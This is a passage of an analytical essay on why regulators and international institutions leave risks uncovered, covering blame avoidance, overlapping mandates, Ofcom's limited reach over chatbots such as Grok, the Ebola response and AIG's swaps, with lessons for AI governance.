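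That second result has not held up well. *A cross‐cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in the original Western setting and extended it to Hong Kong and South Korea, with 3,600 participants. It found that contracting out to private firms did help politicians avoid blame. A survey experiment by Marvel and Girth (2015) varied the type of provider and the number of links between politicians and the service, and found mixed support for the idea that either affects how much people blame politicians. Delegation can evidently deflect blame, but which kind does so seems to depend on the place and the service. Poor street repairs are also much less serious than a disaster, after which journalists and courts would examine much more closely who had decided what.

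### When nobody is decisive

People may also behave worse in a group because their own choice seems unlikely to matter. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered participants money for agreeing to the killing of mice. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, eight people decided at the same time, and eight mice died if even one person agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups. An earlier version of the study, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk 2013), reported that people were more likely to choose killing the less they felt their own choice affected the outcome.

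More mice would have died under the rule even if it had changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose 70% of people refuse. If each person decides alone, 70% of the mice survive. In groups of eight, the mice survive only if all eight people refuse, which happens about 6% of the time, so about 94% of the mice die.

Participants could therefore tell themselves that somebody else would probably agree anyway. This excuse is weaker than it sounds if the refusal rate is the same 70%. One person's refusal then makes a difference only if the other seven also refuse, which happens about 8% of the time, but in that case it saves eight mice. On average, a refusal saves about two-thirds of a mouse, not far short of the one mouse it saves when a person decides alone. The excuse is much stronger if people expect only half of the others to refuse, because the average then falls to about 0.06 of a mouse.

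AI governance has the same structure when a developer needs permission from only one of several authorities. Each authority can reason that if it refuses, the developer will just get permission from another. The more authorities reason this way, the more likely that is to be true.

### Catastrophes with an unknown threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran games about climate change in which players had to contribute enough between them to avert a catastrophe. Their main result was that cooperation collapses when players do not know how much is enough, even if they understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this result to AI.

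For example, suppose ten countries face a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If they know that contributions totalling 100 will prevent it, each can give 10. A country that kept its 10 would bring on the disaster and lose 50, so it has good reason to pay if it expects the others to pay.

Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. Once contributions are in that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 0.5 to the country that contributes the unit and costs it 1, so the country does better by keeping it. All ten countries together gain 5 from the same unit. The countries have as much reason to avoid the disaster as before, but none can be sure that its own contribution will decide whether it happens.

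Mengesha emphasises a different mechanism, in which players who are unsure how others will respond expect less of them and so contribute less themselves. Both mechanisms could operate in AI governance. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to become catastrophically dangerous, and a government that delays a release for a month usually cannot show that the delay mattered. Developers publish capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions, but each sets its own. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. Such a rule is understandable for a company that fears being undercut, but it also lets one developer's failure to cooperate spread to others.

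The comparison with AI has limits. Players in these games lose their own money in a catastrophe, whereas agencies usually do not. Agencies can also sign agreements and penalise those who break them, which would change the payoffs in the ten-country example.

### From students to agencies

Government agencies have advantages that the students on the intercom lacked. They employ specialists, often have days or weeks to respond, and can call one another. Fischer and colleagues found the bystander effect weaker when the bystanders knew one another, so regular contact between agencies may help in ways besides sharing information. Some agencies also have a legal duty to act, whereas nobody in the seizure experiment had been put in charge.

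That duty does not extend beyond the agency's mandate. An official who notices a danger outside it is in much the same position as the students and may have more to lose. A student risked brief embarrassment by raising a false alarm, while a regulator may face a lawsuit, a hostile minister or a smaller budget. The hesitation can also occur twice, first among colleagues within an agency who each expect another to raise the matter, and then between agencies.

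The findings on blame probably carry over better, because they concern the people who judge a decision as well as those who make it, and voters and members of parliament have no special training in assigning blame. An official inquiry that reconstructs who delegated what to whom may not change whom they blame. The recipients in Zurich knew exactly who had passed on the decision and still deducted most of the points from the player who received it.

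## How regulators avoid blame and draw their mandates narrowly

Government agencies can be reluctant to take on a new task because it brings new ways to fail in public. Many people assume instead that agencies always want to grow. If officials mainly sought bigger budgets and wider jurisdiction, several agencies would compete to regulate a new danger, and uncovered risks would be rare.

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore try to keep awkward issues off the agenda, leave hard decisions to others, find scapegoats, or switch to the popular position.

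The same reasoning applies to regulators, especially where disasters are rare. Hardly anyone notices when a regulator prevents a catastrophe, but everyone knows whom to blame if it accepts responsibility for a risk and fails. A regulator that declined the responsibility can truthfully say that the risk was outside its mandate.

### Agencies that turn work down

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) contains many examples of American agencies that resisted new work, several of which davekasten, a policy consultant, recounts in a review of the book. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because it could never "solve" drug trafficking the way it could solve a kidnapping. The Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, even though it made up two-thirds of the department's budget, which suggests that growth was not its only aim.

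The Social Security Administration could not refuse the unwelcome task of administering disability benefits, which meant deciding whether each applicant qualified. Its staff had been proud of getting pension cheques out on time, and had even cheered longer opening hours that made life easier for pensioners. After taking on the new work, the agency missed deadlines, morale collapsed, and it fell into a long conflict with Congress.

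As davekasten reads Wilson, agencies resist new tasks less from fear of blame than because their culture favors the work they already do. A government could offer legal protection or clearer expectations to officials who refuse responsibility for a new risk because they fear blame, but that would do little for an agency whose staff think the task belongs to another profession. davekasten lists preparing for superintelligent computer programs among the tasks that may not suit existing agencies, and suggests creating new agencies that want such work, though Congress may be reluctant to create them.

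Wilson's examples show that agencies sometimes refuse work, but not how often. Agencies also fight over jurisdiction, and Wilson doubted that anyone would ever produce a general theory of organisations.

### Three kinds of blame avoidance

The political scientist Christopher Hood examined how officials protect themselves. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, distinguishes strategies of presentation, agency and policy.

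Officials can use presentational strategies to affect how people see an event, such as putting a favourable slant on the story or keeping a low profile until it passes. In *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*, Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015) analysed how Israel's banking regulator answered public comments between 1996 and 2012. The regulator tended to deny claims that it regulated too much. It was more likely to admit a problem when critics said it regulated too little, but it mostly blamed others.

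Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for example when a minister moves inspections to an arm's-length body. *Blame Games in the UK*, part of a comparison of political controversies in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, found that British opposition politicians and journalists overwhelmingly attack such bodies, often without testing whether the minister could be held to account. The minister can stay fairly passive and has a strong incentive to leave the underlying problem alone. This makes gaps in mandates harder to close, because the politicians who could propose a change in the law feel the least pressure. The regulator expects to take the blame for whatever its mandate includes, so it has a reason to read that mandate narrowly. In the European Union, national ministers can also blame Brussels, and EU officials can blame the member states that carry out EU rules.

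Policy strategies limit blame through choices about what to do and how to do it, such as following a strict protocol. Wilson's account of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, fits this pattern. Its inspectors concentrated on clear safety violations, which were easy to write up, and neglected health hazards that mattered more but were hard to measure. A citation for a missing guard rail is easier to defend than a judgement about the long-term effects of a solvent.

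Such habits can also create unintended blind spots. Inspectors who spend years looking for missing guard rails become good at finding them, and their forms, training and statistics come to reflect that skill. Staff at a government institute that scores AI models one at a time could similarly stop noticing dangers that arise only when models work together. They would not be ignoring these dangers on purpose, so a promise to shield them from blame would not help.

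It is hard to prove that officials chose a particular arrangement to avoid blame. Boerbaitz raises this objection against Hood in *Book Review — The Blame Game*. A director who hands decisions to an expert board may want better decisions, a scapegoat or both, and will mention only the first. Hood replies that the motive doesn't always matter, since a defensive reorganisation can still improve an agency's work, and public quarrels over blame sometimes help establish who was responsible.

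An earlier study suggests that avoiding blame explains part of what regulators do. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) examined six British systems for regulating risks to see how they responded to demands for more openness. Only three faced substantial pressure. The organisations in those three responded differently, and the overall pattern fitted a mixture of two hypotheses, only one of which emphasised preventing blame.

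### Reputation, and why agencies sometimes claim new territory

Fear of blame alone cannot explain why a regulator would volunteer for a new task. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a broader theory, in which regulators protect their reputations. An agency's reputation is what its audiences, such as legislators, companies and the press, believe about its particular abilities and duties. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) traces the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly to its reputation, which also constrained it. Carpenter advises anyone trying to explain a regulator's behaviour to "look at the audience, and look at the threats".

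*Taking Stock*, Maor's review of research on this theory, lists four things that audiences judge: whether an agency does its job, protects the people it serves, has the necessary skills, and follows the rules. These can conflict. When a regulator stretches an old law to stop a new danger, the public may see it as protective while a judge may see it as acting outside the law. *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses* (Bach, Jugl and colleagues, 2022), a study of Germany's financial regulator, likewise describes choosing which aspect to emphasise as difficult.

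Carpenter also stresses that an agency gains most from showing it can do something no other body can. If so, a danger that five bodies could address is unattractive to all of them, because success would not set any of them apart. This gives agencies another reason to neglect a regulatory commons, besides the shared credit and blame that Buzbee described.

Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, argues that a regulator is most likely to claim authority over a new technology when its own reputation is at stake. This tends to happen when the regulator learns that the technology may do more serious harm than it had thought, or when a rival tries to establish authority over the technology or fails to do so despite an official requirement. Maor traced the events that led the FDA to claim authority over gene therapy, complex laboratory tests, human tissue transplants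 and human cloning, and found that they supported this prediction.

If Maor is right, overlap can sometimes lead a hesitant regulator to take responsibility, since a rival's move may push it to act. But all four cases involve the FDA, an unusually powerful agency, and in all four it claimed jurisdiction. A fair test would also need technologies that the FDA could have claimed but didn't. The first route also depends on evidence of serious harm reaching the regulator, which did not happen in the water-plant case.

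### What a banking regulator chose to talk about

The most direct evidence on when regulators stay silent comes from the same Israeli regulator. *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence* (Maor, Gilad and Bloom, 2013) used quantitative content analysis to study how it responded to opinions expressed publicly about it from 1998 to mid-2009. The regulator tended to respond on core subjects where its reputation was weak and on subjects where its reputation was still developing. It tended to stay silent where its reputation was strong and on matters outside its distinct jurisdiction.

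Blame avoidance theory predicts that a regulator will stay silent on matters outside its jurisdiction, because commenting on a problem invites people to associate the regulator with it. Officials may also stay silent because they have little useful to say about a subject over which they have no authority, or because they do not want to interfere with colleagues who have that authority. The study measured only public statements, so it does not show whether the regulator was privately warning anyone. Maor adds that agencies may keep silent because politicians want them to.

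Critics have also suggested that what the agency appears to emphasise could depend as much on how the news media work as on any plan of its own. Maor replies that agencies vary their responses too systematically for that to be the whole explanation. Research on the US Federal Reserve found a similar pattern. When the Fed was more worried that its policies might be reversed, it talked more about subjects on which its reputation was weak or not yet established.

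To stay silent, a regulator has to control what its staff say. Maor mentions central control of outside communication, written rules about what staff may say, and penalties for breaking them. These are ordinary precautions for a bank regulator, whose careless remarks could start a panic. But similar rules could also stop a junior official from reporting a danger outside the agency's mandate to people who could act on it.

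### Ofcom and the chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had to say publicly how far its authority over chatbots extends. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Some chatbots fit none of the categories Parliament wrote.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), published on 18 December, explained that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

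People used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, including children, and shared them on the social network X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Grok was also available as a separate service, but Ofcom (2026) wrote in a 3 February update that it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images on that service.

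Suppose two people make the same illegal image of a neighbour. The first uses Grok's account on X, where other users can see the result, so X has legal duties to reduce the risk of such images spreading and to take them down quickly. The second uses the separate Grok service and keeps the image private, so the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply to the provider. If the image is pornographic, the provider must check users' ages, but age checks do not protect the neighbour.

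Even a chatbot that can search the web would not necessarily be covered. Ofcom reads the Act as applying to what users find in or through search results, but not to an image the chatbot generates without searching. By the same reasoning, the duties on illegal content would not apply if a chatbot wrote instructions for a weapon without searching the web and only one user could see them.

The separate Grok service still came under some scrutiny. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI, partly to establish whether they had built in safeguards against using personal data to make harmful images. Overlap helped here because the second regulator worked under a different law with different limits.

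### Telling a legal limit from a convenient one

A regulator that says "this is not our job" may be right, because agencies have only the powers that legislatures give them. A regulator that exceeded those powers would be a version of the unaccountable owner described earlier. Ofcom gave this explanation when it said that it could act only on harms the Act covers and that any change in its powers was up to the government and Parliament.

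American agencies also have legal reasons for caution. Adler observes in *The Delegation Doctrine* that the Supreme Court has recently focused on whether Congress gave an agency the power it wants to use. The Court also overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, ending the doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) point out in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* that judges must still show restraint where a law gives an agency discretion. Even so, an agency that applies an old law to a new technology risks a long lawsuit and a ruling that narrows its powers further. Its lawyers may well recommend the safer reading even if nobody at the agency is worried about blame.

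But courts also reject some refusals to regulate. Buzbee (2019), in *Agency Statutory Abnegation In the Deregulatory Playbook*, examines agencies that suddenly declare they lack a power they used to claim. Agencies did this especially often in 2017 and 2018, under President Trump, to justify deregulation, and Buzbee finds that courts have persistently rejected the strategy. In an earlier example, from 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency reversed its position of a few years before and concluded that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate greenhouse gases as a cause of climate change. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did cover these gases.

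A regulator's history is one of the best clues to whether it is claiming a limit on its powers to avoid blame. A limit is more credible if the regulator described it before anyone was angry than if it first appears as the task becomes unpopular. Ofcom does well on this test because it published its three conditions eighteen days before it contacted X about Grok. A regulator that read its powers narrowly for difficult tasks and broadly for attractive ones would also be suspicious.

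Ofcom's use of its existing powers also suggests that it was not using the law as an excuse, since a regulator doing that would more likely have stayed away from chatbots altogether. Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information and considered investigating whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks. As SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* reports, it also opened an investigation into age checks at Novi, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters.

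The British government was under pressure over Grok and could have told Ofcom to do more under the existing law. Instead, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised in February 2026 to "move fast to shut a legal loophole", according to Daily Sabah's *UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry*. This supports Ofcom's reading of the law, since the government had reason to prefer a different one. However, ministers may also find it easier to announce a new law than to explain why the existing one, which they had praised, left chatbots out.

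The strongest evidence of whether a limit is genuine would usually be in the agency's internal records, which outsiders rarely see unless a court or an inquiry demands them. The limit is probably genuine if the agency's lawyers advised that it had no power and managers then dropped the matter, but probably not if managers first decided that they did not want the task and then asked for a legal reason. Outsiders can, however, watch how an agency responds when a legislature offers to fill the gap. Ofcom said it was supporting the government's work on possible changes, whereas the Department of Agriculture tried to get rid of a programme that was unquestionably its own.

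The public evidence suggests that the law did limit Ofcom's powers. Criticising a regulator in that position achieves little, because only a change in the law can give it the missing power. If an agency is using the law as an excuse, new powers may not be enough. The legislature would also have to impose a duty to act and name someone who can demand an explanation when the agency does nothing.

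## Comparative research on overlapping international institutions

Research on regime complexes studies what happens when the mandates of international organisations clash or leave something out. A legislature can grant a national regulator a power it lacks, but international organisations have no legislature above them. Governments have to negotiate a remedy instead, and some may prefer to leave the mandates as they are.

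### Five sets of rules for plant genes

Raustiala and Victor developed the idea of a regime complex from the history of property rights in plant genes. For centuries nobody owned these genes, and anyone could take a seed and breed from it. In the 1970s and 1980s, biotechnology made genes look valuable. Companies wanted patents on the varieties they improved, while developing countries rich in wild plants wanted to own the raw material and share in the profits.

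Five international arrangements each covered part of the governance of plant genetic resources, and none took precedence over the others: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of crop research centres with large seed collections, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

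Governments took their demands to the institutions where they expected to do best, a practice known as forum shopping. Developing countries dominated the FAO, which in 1983 declared all plant genetic resources a common heritage, including varieties that companies had bred. The United States took its case for patents to the trade talks that created the WTO, where it could offer access to its market in return. Developing countries then used the biodiversity talks to pursue the profit-sharing they could not get in the trade talks. The WTO and the biodiversity convention have broadly the same members, but trade ministers dominated one and environment ministers the other, so many governments signed up to two sets of rules that partly undercut each other.

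A government can also try to change existing rules by moving an issue to a different forum, which Alter and Raustiala call regime shifting. If critics say it is violating one agreement, it can insist that complying with another prevents it from doing what they demand. Political leaders claim credit for belonging to institutions that address a problem on paper, then blame those institutions when the problem persists, and the institutions can blame one another. Overlap therefore makes the blame avoidance described in the previous section easier, because there are more institutions to blame. Overlap probably favours rich countries, which can afford to send lawyers and delegations to every forum and can credibly threaten to leave, although some scholars think that experts, campaigners and international officials also gain influence.

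Rules written in different institutions tend to conflict. Negotiators often try to prevent this with a savings clause, a provision stating that a new treaty does not affect an older one, though lawyers dispute how well such clauses work. Governments sometimes create a conflict on purpose to force a renegotiation in another institution. When facing a deadline, they often choose vague wording and leave whoever applies the rules to work out what they require.

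Crop research centres had kept their collections open to all, but the 1992 biodiversity convention recognised each state's rights over its own plants. The centres tried treating seeds collected before and after 1992 differently, which proved expensive and hardly workable because a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains. About a decade after the convention, a new treaty created a common pool for 35 food crops and 29 feed crops, and required those who profited from it to pay into a conservation fund. Raustiala and Victor regard this as typical of regime complexes, where people try easier fixes first and negotiate a new agreement only when those fail. A decade of confusion may be tolerable for seeds, but it would not be if the question were who may halt a dangerous AI model.

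Researchers have written much less about gaps, perhaps because a problem that no institution took up leaves hardly any record to study, whereas two conflicting treaties leave a record of quarrels. Alter and Raustiala note that some goals can fall between the mandates of specialised bodies, and that protecting biodiversity may not be the main purpose of institutions whose rules affect it. They also concede that scholars have been better at mapping regime complexes than at showing how complexity changes outcomes. They raise but do not answer the question of whether existing institutions feel less obliged to deal with a problem once governments create a new body for it.

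### How much fragmentation is too much

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) applied the idea to a much larger problem and were fairly hopeful. They argued that governments differ so widely in what they want to do and can do about the climate that a single comprehensive system is unlikely to work. A loose set of institutions can adapt more easily, and diplomats may achieve more by improving it than by pursuing one universal treaty.

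The best-known defenders of regime complexes supported them only conditionally. The 2010 version of their paper, the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, warns that dispersed institutions can produce chaos, multiply vetoes and end in gridlock. It proposes six tests for a regime complex, including coherence, effectiveness and accountability, and judges that the climate arrangements of the time did poorly on all six.

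Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, ask how closely the institutions are connected, whether their basic norms conflict, and whether the most important countries support the same ones. They distinguish three degrees of fragmentation:

- **Synergistic:** nearly every country belongs to a core institution, and the others fit closely around it. The ozone treaties come near to this, since each amendment added new substances under the same umbrella.
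- **Cooperative:** the institutions are loosely connected and some important countries stay outside the core, but they avoid open conflict. Climate governance in 2009 was mostly like this, with the United States inside the UN climate convention but outside its Kyoto Protocol.
- **Conflictive:** the institutions are largely unconnected, their norms clash, and major countries back different ones. The example is plant genes.

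Biermann and colleagues review the arguments on each side and conclude that moderate fragmentation has both significant costs and significant benefits, while a high degree probably makes governance perform worse. This is their judgement of a mixed literature, illustrated with climate policy, and they did not measure performance across many fields.

Their discussion of small agreements is the part most relevant to AI. A few like-minded countries can agree faster and may accept stricter rules. But the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which rich countries negotiated quickly, had attracted few developing countries two years later. China and India joined only after substantial changes to its basic structure. Developing countries still contributed little to ozone depletion then, so there was time to bring them in. An agreement among the few countries that can train frontier models would likewise cover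 most of the danger at first, until developers elsewhere caught up.

### Who answers for a climate pledge

As cities, companies and charities joined governments in making climate pledges, it became less clear who answered to whom. Widerberg and Pattberg (2017), in *Accountability Challenges in the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, used a database of such initiatives and a framework of six elements of accountability to identify three difficulties. Accountability was shifting from the UN climate convention to a more complex network. Reporting, especially on what the initiatives had achieved, remained a problem despite extensive new data. The available sanctions and their effectiveness were poorly understood.

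A follow-up study, *Hybrid accountability in cooperative initiatives for global climate governance* (Widerberg, Pattberg and Brouwer, 2019), looked more closely at sanctions in four of 89 initiatives, using documents and interviews with 12 people from the initiatives and their participants. Two of the four issue certificates. A biomaterials producer that fails an audit can lose its certificate, and a transport company that does not cut emissions by 20% within five years does not get its star. The other two rely on disclosure. One publishes the emissions and targets of states and regions. It drops those that stop reporting but does nothing about those that miss their targets. The other recruits investors who promise to reduce the carbon in their portfolios, and its representative said it would not "punish or exclude a member for being unsuccessful".

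The initiatives are reluctant to punish members because they want to keep them, and members tend to join when they already have a plan they expect to fulfil. Four initiatives cannot represent all 89, but the result is more worrying because Widerberg and colleagues deliberately chose ones whose main function was to set standards and commitments, where accountability should be easiest to find. The two disclosure schemes provide information, but a forum in Bovens's sense may never form to assess it.

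In *Problems of Democratic Accountability in Network and Multilevel Governance* (2007), the political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos argued that policy networks weaken democratic accountability because officials, experts and interest groups dominate them, few elected representatives take part, and outsiders can hardly see who made a decision. Responsibility is even harder to trace when several levels of government are involved. Network members answer to one another, since a reputation for unreliability would hurt them among colleagues, but this is no substitute for answering to the public. In *Accountability and Multi-level Governance* (2010), Papadopoulos added that such arrangements can increase total accountability, through auditors, courts and peers, while reducing democratic accountability. Both articles rely on conceptual arguments and existing research, and do not measure how often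 voters or parliaments lose control.

*An accountability deficit?* examines whether networks of civil servants from different countries, many of whom work for agencies outside any ministry, make it hard for officials to account to politicians. Researchers have assumed that they do, but this is still open to dispute. The paper tests the assumption by sorting networks by their function and style of governance. Function matters for AI testing institutes that cooperate across borders. They take little power away from any parliament by swapping test methods, but would take a great deal if their network in effect decided which models were safe.

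### When overlap gave a second chance

Overlap has also let some governments act when others would not. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, but California passed its own climate law and a group of US states set up an emissions programme. The European Union designed its carbon market around the Protocol, but could have started it even if the Protocol had never come into force. Alter and Raustiala mention the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which governments set up in 2002 as a more flexible alternative to the World Health Organization. They also cite scholars who think that rival institutions improve accountability because each gives critics another place to challenge the rules.

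These examples show that a second institution can get something done after the first has stalled, but not that it solves the problem. Widerberg and colleagues point out that global emissions kept rising while climate initiatives multiplied.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2014

In public health, WHO was clearly the lead body. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give its director-general the power to declare an international emergency. WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the epidemic was out of control, and WHO declared an emergency on 8 August. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa.

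The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts convened at the request of WHO's governing board, concluded that WHO did not have the capacity or culture to run a full emergency response. Its staff were used to giving technical advice and setting norms. WHO had no core fund for emergencies, and the dues that governments paid unconditionally made up less than a quarter of its budget. The panel also faulted governments, many of which had not built the disease surveillance that the International Health Regulations require. Nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other restrictions that it had not recommended.

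Most of these problems came from a mandate without enough money to carry it out. But lack of money does not explain the late declaration, because declaring an emergency costs little and the director-general already had the power to do it. The panel found it unclear why warnings in May and June had not produced an adequate response. To that extent, the organization was responsible for the risk and failed to act on it adequately.

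WHO answers to its member states, which had underfunded it and neglected their own duties under the International Health Regulations. Because they share the blame, they are poorly placed to judge WHO and have a motive to settle for general lessons. An international AI body would be in a similar position to WHO if it depended on a few governments for its budget and on their companies for its information.

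Overlap helped somewhat. Médecins Sans Frontières could not declare an emergency, but it was treating patients and raised the alarm. In September the UN created a special mission to lead the response. The panel still advised against putting a new agency in charge of emergencies. It wanted WHO to keep the lead, with a $100 million contingency fund and an intermediate level of alert. An intermediate alert would suit AI as well, because an official who can only stay silent or declare a full emergency has a strong reason to wait.

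### The argument over AI

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied this research to AI in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), drawing on the history of other international regimes. A central body would carry more political weight, make forum shopping harder and spare small countries the expense of attending many meetings. But it could be slow to set up and hard to change. Its founders would have to choose between strict rules that deter countries from joining and lax rules that achieve little. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate.

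In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued more firmly against centralisation. They call the existing institutions a weak regime complex, with a few links between bodies that mostly work alone. For instance, four organisations were writing AI standards, so companies could choose among them. Fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to put the proposed tools into practice. Roberts and colleagues would still rather strengthen these institutions than build an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. They argue that AI policy covers too many loosely related problems and that AI lacks nuclear technology's physical bottlenecks. Their priority is an authoritative source of expertise that other bodies can align around, and they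 suggest the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as a stopgap.

This argument is persuasive for AI policy as a whole, which ranges from biased hiring software to autonomous weapons, but weaker for the much narrower subject of catastrophic risk from frontier models. Roberts and colleagues themselves observe that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is highly concentrated, so agreement among China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. They also name shirking as a drawback of regime complexes. They reply that the boldest climate pledges have been the most credible, but those pledges came from actors who volunteered, so they are little evidence about a danger for which nobody has volunteered.

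The Carnegie Endowment study also expects many institutions and divides their work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing AI's benefits, and protecting collective security. It expects several arrangements to share each function, so there might be no lead body even for collective security, which includes preparing for existential risks. The study recommends that countries agree on common principles from the outset, and cites the governance of cyberspace as a warning about discord among major powers.

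Governments have since taken their own positions on centralisation. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which fits Alter and Raustiala's prediction that rising powers would found new institutions instead of reforming old ones. In August the UN General Assembly agreed to create an independent scientific panel on AI, which resembles the source of expertise that Roberts and colleagues wanted, though its role is advisory. In September the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI. AI governance was moving towards the conflictive end of Biermann and colleagues' third criterion, which is whether the major countries support the same institutions.

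## Official inquiries: financial regulators before the 2008 crisis

The US Congress, unlike the members of an international organisation, could reassign powers among its regulators by passing a law. Even so, dangerous lending grew for years under the regulators' supervision before the financial crisis of 2008. Lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not afford them, and banks packaged the loans into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, the securities lost value. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, credit markets largely stopped working, and the US government rescued some of the largest financial companies.

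Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis. In its January 2011 report, the commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and made two criticisms of financial oversight. The first was that deregulation had opened gaps in oversight and the government had let firms pick their regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor". The second was that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Only the first criticism concerns how mandates were divided, and redrawing mandates does little to make a regulator use the power it already has.

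Several authorities shared the work:

| Authority | Main responsibilities before the crisis |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank | Companies that own banks, some state-chartered banks, and certain rules for all mortgage lenders |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly lend for homes, and the companies that own them |
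| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Deposit insurance, and many state-chartered banks |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities markets and brokers |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures markets |
| State authorities | Insurers, state-chartered banks and most independent mortgage lenders |

### AIG's swaps

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance company by stock market value. One of its units, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a particular debt is not repaid.

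Swaps resemble insurance, but the law did not treat them as insurance, so AIG did not have to hold reserves against them. AIG had also agreed to hand over collateral if the debts it covered lost market value or its own credit rating fell. For example, if a bank paid AIG $1 million a year to cover $1 billion of mortgage securities and their price fell by 20%, AIG could owe the bank up to $200 million in collateral, even if every homeowner was still paying. In September 2008, collateral demands and losses from lending out securities left AIG short of cash. At the peak of the rescue, the Fed and the Treasury had committed about $182.3 billion specifically to AIG, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. The Fed's loans were later repaid in full.

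Congress had deliberately left the swaps without a regulator. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 put most over-the-counter derivatives, which two parties trade directly instead of on an exchange, beyond the reach of federal and state regulators. Two years earlier, the CFTC under Brooksley Born had asked whether these contracts needed more regulation. The heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC objected, and Congress temporarily stopped the CFTC from acting. The risk therefore went uncovered even though one regulator had tried to address it. Born, who later sat on the Inquiry Commission, emphasises the industry's political influence, including the $2.7 billion that the financial sector spent on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis (Born, 2013).

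AIG as a whole did have a supervisor. Because it owned a small savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw the entire group. The bank had $1.1 billion of assets in 2010, while the group had more than $1 trillion in 2008. The OTS had sought a larger role. The European Union required foreign financial groups operating there to have a single home supervisor for the entire group, and the OTS persuaded European officials that it could do this for AIG. It wrote that "AIG and its subsidiaries are subject to consolidated supervision by OTS".

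*September 2008*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on AIG's rescue, describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw the company. In July 2007, after a limited review, the OTS judged the risk in AIG's credit default swaps too small to measure and put off a closer look until the following year. A week later, AIG received its first demand for collateral from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. AIG reported billions of dollars in losses in February 2008, but the OTS did not begin an in-depth review until September, ten days before AIG asked the Fed for help. It finished the review more than a month after AIG failed.

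John Reich, a former director of the OTS, told the Inquiry Commission that the agency's attempt to supervise AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant". He said the agency had thought it could grow into the responsibility. The OTS had sought this hollow mandate, which fits the old view that bureaucrats try to expand their powers better than it fits blame avoidance.

After the collapse, Reich also said that he had never been sure what authority the OTS had over AIG Financial Products, and that the company had slipped through a regulatory gap. This is hard to accept, because the OTS had told European officials that it supervised AIG's subsidiaries and had examined this one. In its defence, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) pointed out that AIG Financial Products was operating long before the agency became AIG's supervisor in 2000. That is a fair point about how the business started, but the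 OTS still had years to examine it.

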